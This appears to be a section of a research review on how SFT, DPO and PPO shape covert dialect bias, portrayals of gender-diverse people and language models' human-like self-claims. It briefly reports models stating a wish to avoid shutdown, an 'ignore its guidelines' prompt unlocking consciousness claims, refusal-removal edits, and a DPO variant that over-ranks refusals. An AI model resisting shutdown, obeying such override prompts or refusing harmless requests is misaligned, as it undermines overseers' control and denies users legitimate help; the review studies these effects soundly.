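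### The same message in two dialects

All of this training targeted prejudice that appears openly in text. A model can also treat people differently because of how they write, even when nobody mentions race. *Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on the general-purpose HH pairs changes this covert bias in Llama 3 8B.

Their measure comes from sociolinguistics. In a matched-guise test, people hear the same message in two accents and describe the speakers. Because the message is the same, any difference in the descriptions reflects attitudes towards the accents. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted the test for language models in 2024 and called their version matched-guise probing.

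One of the texts is a tweet in African American English that begins "Ona phn with my grandma". A second version says the same thing in Standard American English. The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "He says … He is" and record the probability that the model continues with a given trait. Say "lazy" has a probability of 0.3% after the first version and 0.2% after the second. The logarithm of the ratio is $\ln 1.5\approx 0.41$. For a trait $t$, the association score is the average over $n$ pairs of texts:

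$$q(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(t\mid x_i)}{p(t\mid y_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ is a prompt with the African American English version and $y_i$ is the same prompt with the standard version. Barnhart and colleagues then average over nine prompt wordings, because small changes in wording can have a large effect. A positive score means the model associates the trait more with African American English. To measure overt bias, they replace the tweets with words such as "Black" and "White".

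They scored 84 personality traits, which people had rated for favourability in earlier research, and occupations with known prestige ratings. The next table shows the covert scores, averaged over the matched tweets and another set in which the two dialects had unrelated content. The gap is the score for unfavourable traits minus the score for favourable ones, or the score for low-prestige occupations minus the score for high-prestige ones.

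| Model | Unfavourable traits | Favourable traits | Gap | Low-prestige jobs | High-prestige jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.353 | 0.230 | 0.123 | 0.048 | −0.055 | 0.103 |
| DPO | 0.551 | 0.238 | 0.313 | 0.088 | −0.344 | 0.432 |
| ORPO | 0.606 | 0.371 | 0.235 | 0.194 | 0.076 | 0.118 |
| RLOO | 0.426 | 0.281 | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.031 | 0.110 |

All three methods strengthened the association between African American English and unfavourable traits. ORPO strengthened it most, but it also strengthened the association with favourable traits, so the gap between the two is a better measure of prejudice. DPO widened this gap more than the other methods for both traits and jobs, and more than quadrupled it for jobs.

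Barnhart and colleagues call the changes marginal because the trained models kept the base model's overall pattern of associating both very good and very bad traits with African American English and neutral traits with the standard dialect. "Marginal" seems too mild for DPO's effect on jobs, though they report only one run per method, so chance may explain part of that effect.

In the overt test, where prompts named a race, DPO lowered the score for unfavourable traits from −0.055 to −0.351, meaning that the model associated those traits more with white people than before. Someone who tested only for overt bias could therefore conclude that DPO had made the model fairer to Black people, even though its associations with their dialect had become worse. However, the overt scores are less reliable because they are based on only a few racial terms.

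### RLOO as a stand-in for PPO

RLOO's small effect on the gaps may not carry over to PPO. Both methods use online sampling, a separate reward model and the divergence penalty, but RLOO has no critic and treats a whole answer as one action. Its results therefore can't show the effect of an unreliable critic, the problem that Reddy and colleagues emphasise.

RLOO also seems to have learned very little. Its learning rate was one-sixteenth of DPO's, and its batches were 12 times as large, so it made far fewer updates in its single pass through the data. Barnhart and colleagues scored 1,000 answers from each model with two reward models, ArmoRM and OffsetBias. DPO raised both averages. RLOO raised the ArmoRM score only from 0.062 to 0.064, and its OffsetBias score fell from −6.84 to −7.10. The main text names OffsetBias as the reward model that RLOO trained on, but a footnote names ArmoRM, so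 training either lowered the score it was meant to raise or barely raised it. A model that has hardly changed will keep most of its original biases.

The associations changed less when SFT came before DPO. In the matched test of traits, the average change was 0.175 without SFT and 0.053 with it. In the overt test, it was −0.365 without SFT and −0.032 with it. Barnhart and colleagues say that SFT "calcifies" a model's biases. However, the DPO run after SFT also used batches twice as large at the same learning rate, so it made fewer updates, which could explain part of the difference.

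Changing the preference data didn't remove the covert bias either. Barnhart and colleagues tried two other general datasets and also used GPT-3.5 Turbo to translate about 75,000 HH examples into African American English. Training on the translations made the model associate traits in general more with that dialect but left the overall pattern in place. The translated pairs still compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and did not teach the model to judge speakers of the two dialects alike. Like Itzhak and colleagues, the researchers trained only LoRA weights, which may have limited how much any of the methods could change the model.

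### How models write about gender-diverse people

In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of SFT and DPO more clearly. They tested two sizes each of Pythia and Llama, in four versions: the base model, SFT alone, DPO alone, and SFT followed by DPO. The preference data combined HH with OpenAssistant conversations and SHP, a dataset from Reddit.

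Each model continued 90,000 sentences in which a person discloses a gender identity, such as "Alex is genderfluid and". A classifier then labelled how each continuation portrayed the person. The table shows the percentage of negative portrayals for transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people minus the percentage for people with binary identities.

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
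|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

DPO alone clearly narrowed the gap in both Pythia models. Ovalle and colleagues count Llama 7B as a third significant improvement, but its gap changed by only 0.2 points and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. In Llama 13B, DPO alone more than doubled the gap.

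When DPO followed SFT, the final gap was larger than the base model's in three of the four models. SFT caused nearly all of the increase in Llama 13B. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B, DPO added about 3 points to the gap left by SFT. With the same $\beta$ of 0.1, DPO narrowed the gap in Pythia 6.9B when applied to the base model but widened it when applied to the SFT model.

Ovalle and colleagues suggest that this happens because of how SFT uses the data. Some HH conversations include insults or sexual content to demonstrate a refusal. DPO trains on both the chosen and the rejected answer, but SFT on the same dataset uses only the chosen one. Without the rejected answer for contrast, the model may learn to repeat the content. A search for terms such as "transgender" and "non binary" found 1,043 examples in SHP, 250 in HH and 12 in OpenAssistant, including Reddit debates about transgender athletes.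 The researchers didn't retrain a model without these examples, so the explanation remains a guess.

A sympathetic story about discrimination can count as a negative portrayal here, but a model that keeps turning neutral openings into tragedies still gives a distorted picture. Given a sentence about someone living as an out and proud bigender person, the base version of Llama 13B described a transition that was slow but important to the couple. After DPO, it wrote that the person was living a lie and afraid of being fired. Hardship, social rejection and sex were common themes among the texts that changed most.

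In a second test, Ovalle and colleagues took stigmatising sentences, such as one that calls a group unfit for professional work, and wrote each about a gender-diverse group and a binary one. They then compared the DPO implicit rewards of the two versions. In seven of the eight DPO-trained models, the version about the gender-diverse group had the higher reward significantly more than half the time. The highest rate was 91.5%, for Llama 13B after SFT and DPO.

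Like Li and colleagues' first score for stereotype agreement, this percentage ignores the size of the difference and lacks a comparison with complimentary sentences, so DPO might just have made the names of these groups more likely in any context. Ovalle and colleagues also conclude that DPO can preserve a reference model's biases, but the correlations behind this are weak in the Llama models (0.08 to 0.21) and zero or negative in the Pythia models. The evidence that training can amplify the harm is much stronger than the evidence that DPO preserves it from the reference model.

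### How much depends on the data and how much on the algorithm

Whether preference training changes a bias depends largely on the data. Training on preference pairs about stereotypes improved Phi-2's answers to questions about stereotypes. General pairs provided little training signal against Llama 3's association of a dialect with bad traits, because the two answers in a typical HH pair don't differ on that point. SFT data also matters because it changes the model that DPO starts from. Li and colleagues found that SFT caused most of the rise in stereotype agreement under both PPO and DPO.

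The choice of algorithm has had smaller and less consistent effects. In Reddy and colleagues' experiment, replacing GRPO's reward model changed BOLD toxicity by 0.008, while IPO and PPO differed by 0.005. IPO did better on toxicity and PPO on BBQ, but neither improved Llama much.

DPO's wider dialect gaps could reflect a real weakness of the method, since the dialect texts lie outside its preference pairs. But the only online method in that comparison had barely been trained, and Ovalle and colleagues tested no PPO models. For a developer who wants to reduce a particular prejudice, there is better evidence for writing preference pairs about it and checking the SFT examples than for replacing PPO with DPO.

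## Human-like self-presentation and agency: audits of trained models

Barnhart's and Ovalle's teams measured how language models describe people, but models also describe themselves, sometimes as though they had feelings, a past or plans of their own. Audits conflict on whether post-training (SFT and everything after it) makes this more common. Early RLHF strengthened models' stated wish to avoid shutdown, while safety training in later Llama and Gemma models seems to have suppressed claims to agency. Most of these audits compare finished products, so they cannot separate PPO's effect from DPO's. A few open models have public checkpoints from each training stage, and in one of them DPO halved how often the model claimed an inner life.

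### Behaviour, self-ratings and users' impressions

Suppose the student with the late assignment asks an assistant for help, and the assistant replies that it used to dread emailing professors too. This is anthropomorphic behaviour because the reply presents the model as human-like, in this case by claiming past experiences. Researchers measure such behaviour by having people or other language models label the answers.

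Researchers measure mind attribution by asking the model for ratings. They might ask an assistant to rate, from 0 to 10, how far it has intentions, and then ask the same question about a robot, a cheetah or the ocean. If it gives itself a 2, it attributes little agency to itself. These ratings show how the model answers such questions, and are not evidence of whether it has intentions.

The student also forms an impression of the assistant and may feel that it understood. Researchers measure users' impressions with surveys or by analysing how people describe the system afterwards.

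A model can score high on one of these measures and low on another. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, asked the released version of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, whether it was conscious. It denied this in 23 of 25 answers, but when asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life in 24 of 25 entries, with walks by a river and jogs through a park. Training that stops a model from claiming consciousness can therefore leave other human-like behaviour in place.

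### Stated wishes under early RLHF

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) used language models to write large sets of test questions about the views and wishes a model expresses. They tested Anthropic models trained with different amounts of RLHF. More RLHF made the models express a stronger wish to avoid being shut down. According to Šekrst's summary, the RLHF models also endorsed claims to consciousness more strongly than models without RLHF.

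These were answers to questions, so they show stated preferences, such as not wanting to be shut down, but not actions to prevent shutdown. The result still matters historically because it linked agency-like statements to the amount of RLHF within one developer's models. It does not show that PPO was responsible, because DPO did not exist until 2023 and was not available for comparison. If annotators slightly preferred answers with a human-like manner, either method could have amplified that preference.

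### Human-like behaviour in conversation

In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) built AnthroBench, a test that covers 14 behaviours in four groups: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of internal states such as emotions, and relationship-building, which includes empathy and validating the user's feelings.

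A language model plays the user in conversations of five turns. It might open by complaining of burnout and then ask what the assistant enjoyed doing as a child. The 960 openings cover friendship, life coaching, career development and general planning, which gives 4,800 messages from each assistant. Three judge models label every message for 13 of the behaviours, and a behaviour counts as present if at least two judges find it. The remaining behaviour, the use of first-person pronouns, is measured by a word count.

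Ibrahim and colleagues tested four models from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. All four showed similar patterns, and relationship-building was the most common category of behaviour. Each model validated the user in more than half of its messages. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of first appearances came after the opening turn, so a single-turn test would miss them. The opening messages were meant to draw out human-like replies, so the rates do not apply to everyday use.

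To check the labels against people's impressions, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 participants each chat for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The first version was given a system prompt to show many human-like behaviours, and the second a prompt to show few. In a survey of how human-like the chatbot seemed, the first version averaged 4 out of 5 and the second 3.25. Participants who chatted with the first version also used more human terms when describing it in their own words.

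This is good evidence that a model's behaviour changes what users think of it, but it isn't evidence about training methods, because both versions had the same weights and differed only in their instructions. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the four systems resemble each other because developers use similar post-training, which discourages claims to a childhood or family and encourages friendliness. That is plausible, but they tested no base models or intermediate checkpoints. They also suggest running their judges on preference datasets. Comparing the labels for chosen and rejected answers would show whether annotators reward human-like behaviour, much as Sharma and colleagues showed for agreement.

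### Ratings of minds with refusals removed

Developers also train models not to claim to have minds. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, tried to estimate what this training suppresses. They altered the internal processing of the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B so that the models no longer refused requests on safety grounds, then compared each altered model's answers with those of the ordinary version.

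The questionnaire had 18 items about the minds of chatbots, other technology, animals and natural objects, with ratings from 0 to 10. Five more questions were about the model's own agency, consciousness, sentience, personhood and soul. Each model answered every item 100 times in each condition. With refusals removed, self-rated agency rose by 2.87 points and ratings of chatbots' minds by 2.28. Ratings of human minds rose by only 0.74, a borderline statistically significant change.

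Kim and colleagues also tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know or believe. Scores did not change significantly on any of the three benchmarks. The score on one fell by 4.17 percentage points (p = 0.063), so a modest loss remains possible.

The small change for humans suggests that removing refusals did not simply raise every rating. But human minds already scored about 7 out of 10, which left less room for a rise. Questions about physical traits would be a better control. Kim's team used some, such as whether a robot has durability, in a later analysis of the models' internal representations. Asking both versions of each model these questions would show whether unrelated ratings rise too.

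Kim, Street and colleagues published that analysis in July 2026, in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, using the same three models. Self-rated agency rose from 2.78 to 5.80 and ratings of chatbots from 2.41 to 4.39, close to the earlier increases. Theory of mind again did not change significantly. When the researchers strengthened an internal pattern that separates claiming consciousness from denying it, self-rated agency reached 7.21. Šekrst objects that they derived this pattern from the models' own affirmations and denials. Strengthening it shows that the model can produce more affirmations, but not that those affirmations depend on any inner state.

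Other results changed between the two papers. In the March paper, the ordinary models rated chatbots, technology, natural objects and animals below the average of 500 American respondents. In the July paper, only animals were clearly below it, at 4.04 compared with 6.25. The reported effect on belief in God shrank from 2.94 points to 0.23. The July scale ran from 1 to 6 and the models started at 4.58, so a rise of 2.94 would have exceeded the maximum, and the scoring or the baseline must have changed. The increases in self-rated agency look more reliable because they appear in both papers, but one team produced both and the models have at most 9 billion parameters.

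Removing refusals also does not restore the model to its state before safety training, because that training changed many weights and the alteration reverses only one of its effects. Kim and colleagues did compare the internal representations of Llama 3 8B's base and instruction-tuned versions. After tuning, the model's representation of mind attribution was more strongly opposed to its representation of safe requests, while theory of mind showed no such shift. This supports the idea that post-training taught the model to treat claims about minds as unsafe. However, the comparison covers all of post-training, and Meta used SFT, PPO and DPO together on the first Llama 3 assistants, so it cannot separate the effects of these methods.

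### Denial in released models

A much larger survey, DeTure's *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), analysed 4,595 conversations with 115 models and suggests that denial is far from universal. Each model chose a creative-writing prompt "purely for your own enjoyment" and answered it. It then described the quality of its thinking during the task and rated that thinking on 16 scales, including one from automatic to intentional.

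Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations and denied inner experience in 18.0% of the final surveys. Of the 115 models, 84 had denial rates of 25% or less on both measures. The exceptions clustered by developer. OLMo 2 had denial rates of 82% to 87%, and Qwen 3.5 models had similar rates, while Meta's Llama models were near zero. GPT-5.1's denial rate was 5% on the first question and 85% on the survey.

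The clustering is the most useful finding because it suggests that denial depends on developers' choices. The rates need more caution because they come from a single dataset and a language model assigned the labels. DeTure, an independent researcher, describes separate labels for denial and uncertainty in the method, but writes in the limitations that genuine uncertainty received the same label as flat denial. DeTure also wrote the paper with Claude, and Claude models are among those tested.

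The wording of DeTure's survey may explain much of the result. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models more than a hundred questions about consciousness and subjective experience. The models consistently denied being sentient, including the Llama models, which hardly ever issued denials in DeTure's survey. That survey opened with a summary of research on introspection in language models, then asked about the texture of the model's thinking, a question that invites a description more than a yes or no.

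DeTure calls the denials trained misrepresentation, but the survey cannot establish that training produced them or that they are false. It included only released models, so the role of training is inferred, and calling a denial false requires knowing the model's states. Kaiser and Enderby trained classifiers on the models' internal activity to detect untruthful denials, and found no clear evidence of any.

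### How post-training can both raise and suppress these claims

The evidence so far is mixed. Perez and colleagues found more agency-like statements after RLHF, while Kim and colleagues found signs that safety training suppresses them. The findings differ partly because developers encourage some human-like statements and discourage others.

Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) measured the two kinds separately in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*. Their questionnaire has 24 statements about a pleasant inner life, such as "Even little things can make me happy." Another 24 cover distress, loss of control and socially risky claims, such as "Gaining power is one of my ambitions." Both scales run from 0 to 1. They gave the questionnaire to 206 open-weight models, including 67 pairs of a base model and its post-trained version.

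Post-training raised the warmth score in 62 of the 67 pairs, by 0.20 on average. The distress score rose by only 0.04 on average, but individual models' scores changed by up to about 0.4 in either direction. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's fell from 0.47 to 0.08. That model endorsed far more of the distress statements when asked to answer as a typical person, so it could still produce such answers but no longer gave them about itself.

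Some of these increases may have occurred because post-trained models agree more with statements in general, the problem that affected Li and colleagues' stereotype test. On the distress scale, post-trained models agreed more both with statements about being overwhelmed and with statements about staying calm. Models whose warmth scores rose most also tended to show the largest increases in general agreement. Plisiecki and colleagues also restricted base models to the numbers on the answer scale but mostly gave post-trained models the questions as chat messages, so the 0.20 reflects both training and format.

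Even a clean before-and-after comparison would not establish that PPO or DPO caused the change. An earlier questionnaire study, *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), acknowledges that comparing finished models does not identify which differences in training or deployment produced their scores. Developers combine several methods, as Meta did for Llama 3. They also write rules about what a model should say about itself. In its published constitution, for example, Anthropic tells its models to express uncertainty about their consciousness. Such a rule can shape SFT examples, preference labels and rewards.

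The developers of OLMo 2 and Llama both used DPO, yet DeTure found frequent denial in OLMo 2 and almost none in Llama, so the method alone is a poor guide to this behaviour. Training data is a more likely source of the difference. Šekrst found the phrase "as an AI language model" 0.28 times per billion tokens in text similar to OLMo 2's pretraining data, and about 2,664 times per billion in the SFT data. A model trained on those selected SFT examples would learn to introduce itself that way before DPO began.

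### What public checkpoints show about DPO

Measuring what each training stage does requires a checkpoint from the end of each stage, and few developers publish these. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) names this lack as a main obstacle, with OLMo as a notable exception. Šekrst used OLMo 2 1B's checkpoints to test claims about consciousness and other inner states. She asked ten questions directly and collected 25 answers to each. The last row of the table also includes answers to the same questions in four other forms, such as a story about a chatbot and a version that first told the model it had no inner life.

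| OLMo 2 1B | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims an inner life when asked directly | 30.0% | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| Denies an inner life when asked directly | 41.2% | 44.0% | 61.2% | 58.8% |
| Refers to itself as an AI | 1.8% | 31.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% |

SFT taught the model to speak as an AI but hardly changed how often it claimed an inner life. DPO then halved the frequency of those claims. This is the clearest evidence in these audits that a DPO stage reduces one type of human-like claim, although it comes from one small model.

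The preference data could explain the drop. The phrase "As an AI language model" was even more common there than in the SFT data, at about 4,907 occurrences per billion tokens. But this count combines chosen and rejected answers, and the phrase would explain little if it were equally common in both. A simple next step would be to count denials separately in each.

The suppression was also easy to undo. When Šekrst told the model to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, the SFT version claimed to be conscious in 3 of 25 answers and the final version in 19. Without the chat formatting, the final model claimed an inner life in 32.4% of its answers to direct questions, up from 8.0% and about the same as the base model. Post-training had mainly changed what the model said as an assistant in a chat.

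Plisiecki and colleagues tested larger OLMo models. The table gives the two sequences with a score at every stage.

| Model and scale | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B, warmth | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| OLMo 2 13B, distress and risky claims | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think, warmth | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think, distress and risky claims | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

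They conclude that the large changes in distress and risky claims happen during SFT, and that later stages only refine them. OLMo 2 13B fits this well, but its base scores may not mean much. Four of the 24 statements on each scale are reverse-scored, so a model that gave every statement the lowest agreement rating would score about 0.17 on both. The base model scored near that, which suggests it mostly picked low numbers whatever the statement. Part of the jump at SFT may just be the model starting to respond to what the statements say.

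Olmo 3 fits the conclusion less well. DPO raised its warmth score by 0.13, slightly more than SFT did, and the final stage reversed most of that increase. The final stage also lowered the distress score by almost as much as SFT did. The post-trained checkpoints all belong to one model and come after the switch to chat, so the change of format is less of a concern when comparing them. However, each checkpoint answered each statement only once, so differences of this size could partly be due to chance. If DPO did make Olmo 3 warmer, the preference pairs may be responsible, because the chosen answers came from a larger Qwen 3 model with its own style.

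DPO's effect on human-like claims seems to depend on the claim. It reduced claims to an inner life in OLMo 2 1B, left the distress score unchanged in two larger models, and moved warmth in opposite directions. DPO can also affect how a model processes its own text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 32B began to distinguish its own writing from other models' after SFT, but only when a marker showed that the assistant was speaking. After DPO, it did so without the marker. A model could have this ability without claiming any agency.

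Similar audits could cover more models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) puts the same questions, along with 80 variants of each that suggest an answer, to the SFT, DPO and final versions of OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B. Researchers could use the same design for questions about feelings or intentions and run AnthroBench's conversations on each checkpoint to see whether behaviour changes along with self-ratings.

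These checkpoints can be used to separate the effects of DPO from those of SFT, but not to compare DPO with PPO-based RLHF, because none of them was trained with it. In Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the reinforcement learning after DPO uses problems with checkable answers instead of human preferences. It is still unknown whether OLMo 2 would claim an inner life more or less often if it had been trained with PPO instead of DPO. The SFT model and the preference pairs are public, so researchers could train a PPO version from the same starting point and ask it the same questions.

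## Human-like self-presentation and agency: training experiments

No published experiment seems to have trained one model with both PPO and DPO and then measured anthropomorphic behaviour or the attribution of mind or agency.

Each existing experiment uses only one method. DPO made models sound more or less human depending on whether the chosen answers were more or less human-like in tone. Ordinary preference pairs slightly favour the less human-like answer, though possibly for reasons unrelated to tone. The main lesson from the reinforcement-learning experiments is that the reward model can give high scores to replies that sound human but don't fit the conversation.

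### The closest comparison of PPO and DPO

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) compares the two methods directly, but on helpfulness and harmlessness. It trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B to be more helpful and another to be less helpful, and treated the difference between their weights as the direction of helpfulness. It repeated this with three random seeds and measured how similar the directions were, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

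The directions DPO learned had an average similarity of 0.999 across runs, compared with 0.257 for PPO. The paper suggests that PPO is more sensitive to noise in the reward. Whatever the cause, PPO learned something rather different each time, so someone comparing human-likeness with one run per method could easily mistake an unusual PPO run for an effect of the algorithm.

Mind attribution has even less to offer here, because Kim and colleagues altered released models instead of training new ones.

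### Measuring human-like tone

Without a direct test, the next thing to check is whether annotators reward human-like answers.

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, built a measure of human-like tone called HumT. It uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to compare how probable a text $s$ is as the words of a person and as the words of a thing:

$$\text{HumT}(s)=\log\frac{P_{\text{he/she said}}(s)}{P_{\text{it said}}(s)}$$

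As a hypothetical example, if GPT-2 assigned "Hello!" three times the probability after "He said" or "She said" as after "It said", the score would be $\ln 3\approx 1.1$. If a line of computer code were half as probable after a human subject as after "It said", its score would be $\ln 0.5\approx -0.7$. A text that is equally probable after either kind of subject scores zero.

Four students labelled 120 texts as human-like or not, and those they labelled human-like had significantly higher scores. The students knew the project, so they weren't fully independent judges, but they agreed well with each other.

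HumT is a limited measure of self-presentation because it scores only the first 300 characters of an answer. If a model invents a childhood in the third paragraph, the score doesn't reflect it. HumT also measures tone rather than claims. The pronoun "I" is one of the features most strongly associated with high scores, but a model needs it both to claim feelings and to deny them. AnthroBench's labels are better suited to such claims.

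Cheng and colleagues also scored texts for social closeness, status, femininity and warmth, using other sentence openings such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". In model outputs, human-like tone correlated positively with social closeness (0.87), femininity (0.47) and warmth (0.45), and negatively with status (−0.80). Cheng and colleagues worry that an assistant with this voice reinforces the stereotype of women as subordinate helpers. Since GPT-2 produced all of these scores from very similar sentences, some of the correlation may come from the method.

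### Preferred answers are slightly less human-like

Cheng and colleagues applied HumT to five preference datasets: HH, SHP, UltraFeedback, PRISM and LMSys (votes from a website where people compare chatbots). Overall, preferred answers scored a little lower than rejected answers to the same prompts. The gap was largest in PRISM, where preferred answers averaged 0.04 and rejected ones 0.08, making the preferred answers about 4% less human-like by this measure. (The paper's text gives these two averages the other way round, but only this order fits its conclusion.)

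Greetings were an exception, with preferred replies scoring 3% higher for human-likeness, though this difference was not statistically significant. Someone who says hello probably prefers a friendly reply to a curt one. In LMSys, users preferred the less human-like answers even when they asked for advice about their lives.

The worked example in the theory section assumed that annotators choose a human-like answer 60% of the time. If these datasets are typical, annotators more often have a slight preference for less human-like answers, so both PPO and DPO should make a model slightly less human-like. The 4% is a difference in average tone, not a win rate, so the formula for the shared optimum can't predict the size of the change from it.

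It is less clear that tone caused the preference. PRISM's opening turns compare answers from 21 different models, and weaker models may be chattier. In one of the paper's examples from LMSys, a user asks a chatbot how old it is. Dolly, an early open model, replies that it is 30 years old and loses to a model that says it is an AI. People may have rejected Dolly's answer because it was false. PRISM's later turns allow a check, because both answers come from the same model. If preferred answers also score lower in those turns, differences between models cannot explain the gap.

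### What reward models pick up

PPO responds to annotators' preferences only through the reward model, which could exaggerate a weak preference or miss it. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied which features of a pair of answers affect a reward model's success. They trained small reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of PRISM, and did the same with Community Alignment, a dataset in which Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the answers. Each pair was in 20 subsets and missing from five, so they could compare how well the reward models judged it with and without training on it.

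They then labelled every answer for 84 features and used these labels, and information about the users and models, to predict the reward models' performance. The table shows how much some groups of features contributed to that prediction for pairs outside the training data.

| Feature group | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the answer | 0.44 | Same model throughout |
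| Length and complexity | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Emotions | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Politeness | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Anthropomorphism | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Anthropomorphism came last or nearly last in both datasets. This is some evidence against the idea that reward models strongly favour human-like answers, at least when they are trained on these pairs. In PRISM, the feature's small effect was opposite to the trend in HumT, with reward models slightly more accurate on unseen pairs when the chosen answer was the more human-like one.

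However, the feature is narrow. It is another language model's estimate of whether a pronoun for a person or for a thing fits better where an answer's first-person pronouns have been hidden. It differed between the two answers in only 29% of PRISM pairs. The table lists expressions of joy or sympathy under emotions and politeness in its own group, so some of what a user would call human-like is in other rows.

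Verhoeven and colleagues also searched the pairs for recurring differences without a prepared list. In roughly a third of PRISM pairs, the answers seemed to differ in whether they identified themselves as an AI. A reward model therefore has many chances to learn a preference about self-description from this dataset, even if the pronoun feature doesn't capture that difference.

The strong effect of model identity in PRISM adds to the doubt about the 4% gap. If reward models can identify which model wrote an answer from its style, and users consistently prefer some models, tone may matter mainly because it indicates the model. Verhoeven and colleagues did not test DPO, whose implicit reward might learn different cues from the same pairs.

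### DPO towards a less human-like tone

Cheng and colleagues used HumT to select training data for DPO, and called the result DumT. They drew 500 pairs from PRISM, UltraFeedback and LMSys, choosing pairs in which the preferred answer also had the lower HumT score. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on these pairs for ten passes, and trained a second copy on 500 pairs drawn at random. This control separates the effect of selecting for tone from the effect of more DPO.

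On 3,565 test prompts, DumT had a significantly lower average HumT score than the original model and the control. The change was modest for most prompts. DumT's answer scored more than 0.02 below the original model's on about 30% of the test prompts.

The control's average was also below the original model's. This result is more relevant to bias than DumT's, because nobody chose the control's 500 pairs to change the tone. It is consistent with the small preference measured with HumT in the datasets. But Llama 3 8B Instruct had already been through Meta's SFT, PPO and DPO, so the control shows the effect of a little more DPO on a finished assistant, which may differ from the effect of DPO on an SFT model.

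Cheng and colleagues conclude from RewardBench results that DumT maintains the model's performance. RewardBench tests whether a model scores the better of two answers higher. The table shows the overall result and the results for some subsets.

| RewardBench | Original model | DPO on random pairs | DumT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Easy chat comparisons (AlpacaEval) | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
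| Misleading answers (LLMBar, Neighbor) | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Dangerous requests, refusal is better | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Harmless requests, answering is better | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

The overall rise of 0.05 combines very large changes in both directions. Most of them also appear in the control, so they come more from DPO on a small dataset than from the choice of tone. Cheng and colleagues point out that many of these comparisons reward style. In the mathematics subset, 94% of the wrong answers contain the pronoun "I" and almost none of the right ones do, so a model can improve there by penalising that word. In the chat subset, the better answers tend to open with phrases like "Sure, I can help with that!", which DumT learned to avoid.

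The last row, for harmless requests, is harder to dismiss. The control did as well as the original model, while DumT fell to about chance, rating a refusal above a helpful answer roughly half the time. Selecting for tone seems to have caused this drop. If DumT's own answers show the same tendency, it would refuse too often. RewardBench doesn't test this, because it only measures how a model ranks other models' answers.

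Cheng and colleagues also chose the number of pairs and the selection threshold partly because that version did best on RewardBench, which favours the reported score. When they kept only pairs with a large gap in tone, DPO lowered the HumT score less and performance fell. They suggest that these pairs are less diverse and that training on them moves the model away from its earlier tuning in unwanted ways.

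A user survey tested this more directly. For 500 prompts on which DumT's answer was clearly less human-like, three people each compared it with the original model's. The majority preferred DumT on 40% of prompts and the original on 36%, a difference that was not significant. The less human-like tone at least did not put people off, though some called the original friendlier. Others objected to an AI saying it was sorry when it cannot feel anything. Simply instructing the model to sound less human worked much worse, producing stilted answers that people disliked.

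### DPO towards a more human-like tone

Çalık and Akkuş (2025) had the opposite aim in *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*. They used the largest Llama 3 model to write questions and a 70-billion-parameter version to answer each one twice, once in a casual, human-like style and once in a formal, impersonal one. They always labelled the human-like answer as chosen. This gave 10,884 pairs on 256 topics.

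The chosen answers are human-like in much more than tone. In one pair, the chosen answer passes on advice from "my grandma", while the rejected answer explains that a language model has no personal experiences. The training therefore rewards a false claim to have a family over an accurate statement. Making such a claim is anthropomorphic behaviour in both AnthroBench's and HumT's sense.

Çalık and Akkuş trained three released assistants on these pairs for one pass, with $\beta=0.1$ and a small set of LoRA weights. Volunteers then compared each trained model with its original version on 500 questions and picked the more human-like answer, casting 2,000 votes in total. In the table below, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The last column shows the average change on five other benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

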